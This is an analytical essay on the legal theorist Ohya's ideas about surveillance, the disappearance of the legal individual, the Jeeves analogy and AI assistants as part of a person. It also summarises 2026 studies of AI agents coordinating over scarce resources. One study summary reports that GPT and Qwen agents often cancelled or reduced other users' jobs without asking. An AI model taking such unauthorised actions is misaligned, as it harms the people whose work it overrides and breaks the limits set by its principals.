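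Ohya could fairly defend the hyper-panopticon as the least bad choice, because it at least denies anyone a right to watch unseen. But to make the watching equal in practice, people would need elections to remove rulers, courts to hear the accused, and laws that companies must obey. These are institutions of the modern society that Ohya supposed people had been forced to abandon. People who could keep these institutions wouldn't have to choose among his three models. Without them, it is hard to see what would stop the strongest watchers from ruling the rest.

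Watching everyone equally would not resolve Ohya's complaint about profiling either. A system could sort every citizen and minister by the same statistics and still not treat any of them as someone who might decide to act differently than predicted.

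## The individual: what disappears, and whether AI could restore it

Modern lawyers divide the world into persons and things. As Ohya explained in his December 2018 talk, a person can form an intention and carry it out, and is therefore responsible for the results. Most persons are human beings, including children and people with dementia, who receive as much help or supervision as they need. Companies are also persons, because the law treats them as if they had intentions. Everything else is a thing, at the disposal of whoever controls it. A dog's owner may have to pay if it bites a visitor, but nobody is responsible if a volcano buries a house.

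Contract law rests on this division. A contract binds two people because both agreed to it, and the state normally stays out of its terms. Ohya connects this with John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may use force only to stop people harming others, which leaves people free to harm themselves. He sees both as based on what he calls the marriage of freedom and happiness. People differ in what makes them happy, and each is the best judge of her own happiness, so letting everyone choose should also make everyone as happy as possible.

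The individual in this sense is a legal role that people fill. That role could disappear while people went on living much as before, perhaps more comfortably.

### The case for the disappearance

Ohya's argument, pieced together from his writings between 2004 and 2021, has four steps. Law works by threatening consequences, so it needs people who can foresee them and choose. By holding people responsible after they act, law also helps them develop this capacity. Architecture and prediction control behaviour before people act, and can work even if people lack the capacity. Governments and companies that rely on these methods therefore need the individual less and less. In his 2018 slides, Ohya attributes the account of foresight to the 2007 book, and Yohei Nojiri finds the conclusion in that book too. The second and third steps are clearest in the later texts.

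The claim about law describes an ideal better than it describes daily life. Hardly anyone negotiates with an insurer or a railway; customers accept the standard terms or go without, and Ohya says that no real meeting of minds takes place. Lawmakers allow for this by giving such terms less force than a negotiated contract and by regulating insurers and railways directly. So parts of modern law had stopped relying on the customer's foresight before big data arrived. In a 2017 chapter that Ohya cites, the utilitarian Kaoru Ando goes further, arguing that law could also treat people as "human animals", which respond to causes and need not be persons. If he is right, individuals with foresight are essential only to the kind of law that liberals prefer.

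The claim that responsibility forms people is plausible. A teenager who never has to pay for what she breaks gets little practice in thinking ahead. But Ohya supports the claim only with the aims of Bentham's prison and of modern criminal law. Those aims show what reformers hoped for, not how many prisoners or citizens became better at directing their lives rather than more afraid of a guard. Neither the talk nor the 2021 article offers evidence from psychology or criminology.

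Ohya's best example of control that bypasses choice is an air conditioner. The user of an old machine sets the temperature herself. A newer one uses sensors to measure her skin temperature and movements, and adjusts the room temperature without any instruction. She could misstate her preference by setting the old machine to 16 degrees while shivering, but she cannot hold back her goosebumps. The new machine works just as well for a baby or a sleeping adult, and deliberate interference only makes it less efficient.

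Ohya found the same pattern in Japanese convenience stores, where clerks used to press a key to record each customer's apparent age and sex. They had been entering him as a man in his forties for about twenty years. Sensors would prevent such errors by replacing the clerk's judgement. He calls the result "government without persons", in which people still matter in the system, but as objects of observation.

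The claim fits other kinds of architecture less well. Tabata notes that Azuma's "environment-management power" does not enter the mind. In 2018 Ohya defined architecture as control that presupposes people's self-determination and changes the surroundings in which they exercise it. Airport armrests fit this definition, because a tired traveller can no longer lie across the seats but still decides what to do.

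Shinya Oie, who took up Ohya's comparison with medieval Europe, gives another reason for doubt in his doctoral thesis, *人格的自律と技術の影響力* ("Personal Autonomy and the Influence of Technology", 2023). He argues that people nearly always act by means of technology, so they must exercise their autonomy in relation to it. To do this, they must be able to protect themselves from influences that would override their own reasons, and to form their preferences and values under influences that nobody can avoid. Oie points to social media, where the design makes manipulation easier, but some users resist it and others don't, partly because their abilities differ.

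The last step is the weakest, because a capacity can be useless to rulers and still matter to the person who has it. In an example from Ohya's 2021 article, a poor mother with money for one bowl of noodles tells her child that she isn't hungry, and a smart speaker in the restaurant announces that she is and recommends a hot meal. The speaker is correct, and its advice would be good for her health, but it spoils a lie she told for her child's sake. Ohya quotes the rebel in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims "the right to be unhappy", and asks why anyone should want such a right. He doesn't prove that anyone should, but the question only makes sense if somebody is still there to claim the right. His argument therefore supports only the conclusion that institutions have less reason than before to cultivate individuals. Whether people then lose the capacity from lack of use is a separate,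 empirical question.

### Jeeves and his rivals

The 2018 talk illustrates the same worry with P. G. Wodehouse's comic stories about Jeeves, the valet of Bertie Wooster, a rich and amiable young man with little sense. When a swindler is about to make off with a pearl necklace in its case, Jeeves doesn't warn Bertie but slips the case out of the swindler's pocket while helping him with his coat. Ohya sees good reasons for this. Bertie would not have needed a warning if he had better judgement, and a servant who can lose his post at any moment takes a risk by giving unwelcome advice. So Jeeves does what Bertie would want if he understood the situation, and Bertie is grateful afterwards.

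Ohya's term for this is *sakidori*, the anticipation of wants. Bertie at first tries to prove that he can manage alone, then gives up and enjoys being ruled by his valet. Ohya asks whether readers are entitled to laugh at him. Amazon already recommends books based on past purchases, and Ohya thinks it is a short step from there to a service that simply sends them every month.

Ohya considers three ways of coping with a world too complex for people to make choices unaided. Keio University's 2019 profile associates them with America, China and Europe, though the talk's main example of government guidance comes from an American law professor.

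Companies can anticipate what their users want, much as members of parliament do for voters. Under Article 43 of Japan's constitution, members represent the whole people, and voters cannot give them binding orders as they would an agent. Ohya objects that companies face no election and answer to shareholders, so they may act for both sides of the bargain at once.

Governments can instead use "nudges", which the law professor Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed. A nudge makes the better option easier to choose and leaves the others open. If a burger comes with salad unless the customer asks for chips, more people will eat salad, and anyone can still have chips. Sunstein also proposes fitting the default to each person, so that a vending machine offers coffee to a regular coffee drinker as he approaches. To keep people from getting stuck in their habits, he suggests deliberately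 adding chance discoveries to the recommendations. Ohya doubts that a staged discovery is a real one, but he mainly objects that somebody has to guarantee that the algorithm is neutral and reliable.

Sunstein has a good reply, which Oie quotes in his thesis. Because time is limited, someone who had to decide everything actively would have no time left for the decisions that matter to her, so she needs to leave some choices to others to be autonomous at all. Oie accepts this but asks who decides which choices a person can do without, and on what grounds.

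Europe's answer, the GDPR, is to give people legal control over their own data. Ohya objects that this compels people to choose for themselves without making them any better at choosing, when their difficulty was that they could not keep up with the information. In a February 2019 essay, *Two Implications of "Publicness"*, he adds that other people depend on this data too. A town square is open to everyone, so nobody may fence off part of it. Online reviews are useful only if readers can trust them, which is why some shops accept them only from customers who bought the product. If people who broke contracts could have the records deleted at will, nobody could know whom to trust. This is an argument against absolute control over data, and a defender of the GDPR could accept it while keeping most of the rights it grants.

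### A household of one person and one machine

Ohya proposes strengthening the individual by changing what counts as one. He suggests that the law could treat a human being and her AI assistant as a single individual if she controls the assistant. She would then be governed only by herself, with the assistant's help.

One of Ohya's three supporting arguments is practical need. Insurers can now use data to write a separate contract for every customer. Such a contract would look like a classic two-party bargain, so the rules that protect consumers against standard terms might no longer apply, yet few customers could judge what they were signing. Ohya cites the computer scientist Hiroshi Nakagawa, who sees an AI agent that works for the customer as the only solution.

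Ohya also argues from history. For a long time, the "individual" of modern law was a man with property and mature judgement who represented a household to the outside world. In the typical post-war Japanese household, the husband earned the money, the wife controlled the budget, and each depended on the other's abilities. Ohya thinks the legal individual was really this small organisation, so he sees no reason why a woman and her software could not count as one individual too.

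The remaining support is Jeeves's motive. He serves Bertie faithfully because he needs Bertie's approval to keep his post and depends on Bertie's income for his living. If the law could make an AI assistant depend on its owner in the same way, their interests would coincide. People would change from actors into managers, who pursue their own happiness by supervising how decisions are made.

Ohya makes this sound less strange by comparing it with writing. People have stored their memories on paper for centuries and still regard the decisions they base on them as their own. He thinks they could store their attention in the same way. Suppose a shopper has resolved to boycott a company but forgets which brands it owns. When she picks up a product from one of them, her AI assistant reminds her through augmented reality, and she decides whether to buy it. Ohya would count the decision as hers even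 if the assistant had inferred the boycott from her earlier purchases, as long as she had a real chance to check and correct the inference.

This assistant is much more modest than Jeeves, who acted behind his master's back. It tells the shopper something and still lets her choose the product. The difference matters because Ohya had objected in 2004 to a "kind society" that removes options before people notice them. That objection doesn't apply to a reminder, but it would apply to an assistant that hid the product, even if the shopper owned the assistant.

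The household is also an awkward precedent. Ohya acknowledges that it put women and children under the control of its head and that their liberation was progress. Counting several parties as one individual made it easy to overlook who ruled whom. In his new household the machine has the better judgement, so the owner risks becoming a figurehead. Bertie can dismiss Jeeves, but he cannot tell whether Jeeves has served him well. To manage the assistant, the owner needs some of the capacity it is supposed to replace.

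Ohya also concedes that most people cannot build their own assistant, so they will use one that a company supplies, and somebody has to keep that company honest. He considers this easier than the alternatives, because each user would have to oversee only her own assistant and many people have experience of managing staff. That helps users oversee the assistant, but hardly its supplier. Jeeves loses his livelihood if he displeases Bertie, whereas a supplier that displeases a user loses one subscription among millions. The supplier may also answer to shareholders, which was Ohya's original objection to the companies. His proposal therefore still needs public regulation of suppliers, and perhaps a duty of loyalty like the one lawyers owe their clients.

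In the talk, Ohya revises his remedy more than his diagnosis. According to Nojiri, Ohya earlier wanted liberals to restore the logic of the subject, and in 2018 he still wants a unit that decides and takes responsibility. But he no longer requires a human to do this unaided, and he accepts supervision where he once stressed foresight and choice. The proposal did not settle the matter for him, since his 2021 article returns to people as objects of observation and does not offer the assistant as a solution.

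### When everyone has an assistant

Such assistants were speculative in 2018. AI agents can now book appointments and spend money, so researchers can test what happens when many people each have an agent acting for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, against a single coordinator that served everyone. It tested five AI models on 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, each with a scarce resource to share. The study is about coordination and does not discuss Ohya, so the comparison with his proposal is this report's own.

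Separate agents produced worse group results than the coordinator in all four settings, even when they could message each other. In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, against 64 per cent for the coordinator. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. Many agents in large teams never did anything. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking.

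The gap was smaller where users were waiting for software changes to be approved before a release, with the Opus teams achieving 81 per cent and the coordinator 92. In a fully booked clinic, agents had to find places for urgent patients and rebook anyone displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus teams succeeded in 70 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 85. In the setting closest to Ohya's idea, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or lodging, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator fulfilled this request about twice as often as the teams did.

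Giving everyone a faithful Jeeves could thus leave everyone worse served. This is awkward for Ohya, because the alternative, a single coordinator, resembles the central provider whose power worried him. But Paliskara and colleagues also found remedies that kept the agents separate. In the clinic, they told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to use information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The Opus teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from about 70 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. In the software setting, Opus agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did well without any leader. Shared rules thus achieved much of what a central coordinator would, roughly as a liberal lawyer would hope, though somebody still had to write the rules and set the priorities.

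Assistants might also make people more alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip, then added a one-sentence warning that others might follow it. After the warning, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 humans, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the humans 44. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction, but they didn't all choose the same road.

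A very simple difference between AI agents can help them complete more jobs. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to share capacity for eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.00 completed jobs to 7.25 in one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 in another, while a third model did not change its choice. The numbers made the agents differ but contained no information about anybody's wishes, so a person who wants her assistant to express her individuality would need a difference that comes from her.

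### Ohya and Japan's AI principles

Ohya has also worked on rules for AI. According to the 2019 profile, the Japanese government's guidelines on AI development reflect some of his thinking about autonomous persons and the law. Keio University's *Ethics for the Unclear and Unpresent Danger*, a page introducing a video about his research, quotes him as an advocate of the Social Principles of Human-centric AI, which a government council adopted in March 2019. He values their emphasis on dignity, diversity and sustainability, and he says law needs to anticipate risks because technology moves too fast for it. Neither page connects the principles to the 2007 book.

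His 2021 article explains why such principles might be necessary. When people carry out rules, they bring some humanity to the task without being told to. Because an automated system can't do this, its designers have to build human values in from the start. That is a demanding task, and Ohya doubts that human beings can design a perfect system.

Ohya is now studying the legal person directly. Keio University's staff record lists him as head of a project on the development of AI and the "transformation of person", which runs from April 2024 to March 2028 and re-examines basic legal concepts. Japan's database of research grants also lists him as a member of a 2024–2025 project on working alongside AI agents. His recent articles include work on will, contract and the individual in consumer law (2024); artificial general intelligence, society and humanity (2024); and what sustains free elections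 (2025). His abstract for a 2024 chapter on AI and judicial decisions uses the last lines of Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which two men execute K., who has never seen his judge.
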